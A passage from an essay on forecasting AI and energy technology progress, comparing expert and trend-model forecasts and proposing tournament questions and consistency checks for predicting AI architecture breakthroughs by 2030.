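Even the optimists in the AI Digest's survey underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting value of $4.7 billion, when the right one was about $6.4 billion. That explains only part of the error, because many assumed revenue would double or triple, and tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion.

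### Energy forecasts and later costs

Energy technology offers a more systematic comparison between experts and trend models. In the study by Meng and colleagues, which tested old forecasts against 2019 costs, some of the models used Moore's law in a general form, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. The others used Wright's law:

cost = a × (cumulative production)^(−b)

On a learning curve, cost falls by the same percentage each time cumulative production doubles. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* finds that the cost of battery packs falls by 28% per doubling and that production grows by 60% a year. If cumulative production grows equally fast, it doubles about every 18 months, and the cost falls by 20% a year.

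The models predicted costs better than the experts did. Their ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile contained the true cost much more often, and their medians were closer for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an article from the Italian climate research centre CMCC. One likely reason is that the experts were overconfident. Their ranges for 2030 are generally narrower than the models', and *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) describes the same overconfidence in expert technology forecasts more widely. The models also continued the past rate of improvement, while most experts seem to have expected slower progress.

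Meng and colleagues think both methods underestimated progress because government policies and market forces changed the whole sector. Such changes affect several technologies at once, so the six cases provide fewer than six independent tests. None of the forecasts looked more than ten years ahead, and the researchers warn against concluding that models are better in general.

A larger test supports the use of trends where there is enough data. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six formulas on 62 technologies and found that Wright's law forecast costs best. New technologies are harder to forecast. For equipment that makes hydrogen from water, *The structure of technological learning* shows that several defensible versions of a learning model can give very different projections, even with the same learning rate. An architecture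 that nobody has yet trained at full scale has no learning curve.

Experts may be more useful when asked about a technology's characteristics. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes work by Sievert and colleagues (2024), who asked experts how complex a technology's parts were and how much customisation they needed. The researchers then estimated future costs from the history of technologies with similar ratings. In tests on past solar and wind cases, the projected ranges overlapped 83–100% with actual costs. An organiser could similarly ask experts how well a new kind of layer uses existing chips and how much software developers would have to rewrite, but she would have few earlier architectures to compare it with.

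### From trends to breakthroughs

If forecasters underestimated benchmarks, spending and solar power, perhaps they underestimate discrete breakthroughs as well. The Olympiad result gives this argument some support, because a gold-level score is a discrete event and superforecasters gave it only a 2.3% chance. Higher spending than expected should also pay for more experiments. If architecture shifts happen at twice the rate a forecaster assumes, a probability of 20% should be 1 − 0.80², or 36%.

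The main problem with this argument is that the benchmark surprises were mostly successes for language models built on the transformer. People whose forecasts for the MATH benchmark were too low had underrated the existing approach. Some may have expected it to stall, and so expected a successor too soon. Correcting that mistake could lower the estimated probability of an architecture shift.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) argues that individual breakthroughs are unpredictable, while long-term progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy has been impressively regular. A trend can continue when one idea fails because another may take its place, but that doesn't help a forecast about a particular idea or about when a particular design will be replaced.

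In the same 2022 tournament, forecasters were much too optimistic about removing carbon dioxide directly from the air. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes in 2024 and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Forecasters also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be far cheaper than it was. Neither technology had been proven at large scale, so both are closer comparisons for an attention-free model than solar panels are. The no-change rule also worked well on improbable events, which is another reason for caution.

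These errors justify at most a small increase in the running example. A forecaster who sees a one-in-four chance that the underestimation extends to architectures would move from 20% to 0.25 × 36% + 0.75 × 20% = 24%. The case for an increase is stronger for a tenfold gain in sample efficiency, because known methods might achieve it if a laboratory paid for a large enough run. Forecasting that gain is therefore partly a matter of forecasting spending, which past forecasts have clearly underestimated. The case is much weaker for a thousandfold gain, which no known method comes close to achieving.

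### Checks that work before 2030

Sarma and colleagues recommend frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, with a record of how accurate each type of forecaster is. For the two breakthroughs, an organiser could ask questions that resolve by October 2027:

- Will a model with less than 5% attention layers rank among the 20 best on the chosen index?
- Will an independent team confirm that an attention-free model beats a well-tuned transformer at equal compute, in a run of at least 10^23 operations?
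- Will anyone repeat the tenfold saving in text with at least 10 billion tokens?
- Will any of the five leading open developers increase the share of attention layers in its next flagship, as MiniMax did?

The last question matters because a list of only advances would give good scores to anyone who expects nothing to change. The organiser should also include some questions where yes and no seem about equally likely, since these reveal differences in forecasting skill fastest. Each question also has to be precise enough for a judge to answer, and it is doubtful that Metaculus question 14415, on "high-impact" research, is.

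Good scores on these questions would not guarantee a good forecast for 2030. In the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risks, so it was no help in deciding which side to believe. Prieto found that Metaculus forecasts made about two years ahead were no less accurate than those made less than a year ahead. This is mildly reassuring, but a forecast for 2030 must look four years ahead. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. On one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists, and experts gave 9%. If he hasn't, their Brier scores will be 0.0001 and 0.0081, which will separate the groups very little.

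An organiser can check whether forecasts are consistent across deadlines without waiting for outcomes. The probability of an event by 2035 can't be lower than its probability by 2030, and the implied yearly rates should make sense. Suppose a forecaster gives an architecture shift a 20% chance by the end of 2030 and 22% by the end of 2035. Her answers imply that if the shift hasn't happened by the end of 2030, it has only a 2.5% chance (2/80) of happening in the next five years. Yet her first answer implies a chance of more than 5% a year until then. If she believes the field will settle permanently on hybrids around 2030, she should say so.

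Forecasts by Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works on LEAP, show how this check works. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he put the probability that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem at 2% by 2027, 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040. If it hasn't happened by the start of each period, these figures imply a chance of about 15% a year from 2028 to 2030 and 10% a year over the following decade. He gave a low figure for 2027 because the prize rules require a two-year wait, and much of the rise by 2030 comes from the DeepMind chief executive's claim to be close to a solution. That hopeful claim could justify a higher yearly chance before 2030 than after it, so the three forecasts are defensible.

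The organiser could make this assessment only because Mayland had explained his reasons. He also described a pre-mortem, in which a forecaster imagines that she was wrong and works out why. He might have believed too much hype, and scaling and new architectures would disappoint, or he might have overestimated how hard the problems were for AI.

A useful record contains the date, the probability, the exact criteria, the main reasons and the evidence that would change the forecast. When the forecaster changes her mind, she should add a new entry and leave the old ones unchanged, so that she can't later remember being more confident than she was. For the architecture shift, she might record 20% on 7 October 2026 because hybrids still need a few attention layers to retrieve distant text. If an attention-free model solved that problem in 2028, she would know that her reason no longer held, even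 if transformers still led in 2030. When there is only one outcome to check, as in the wager between Frankle and Rush, such a record may be the best way to tell a sound forecast from a lucky one.
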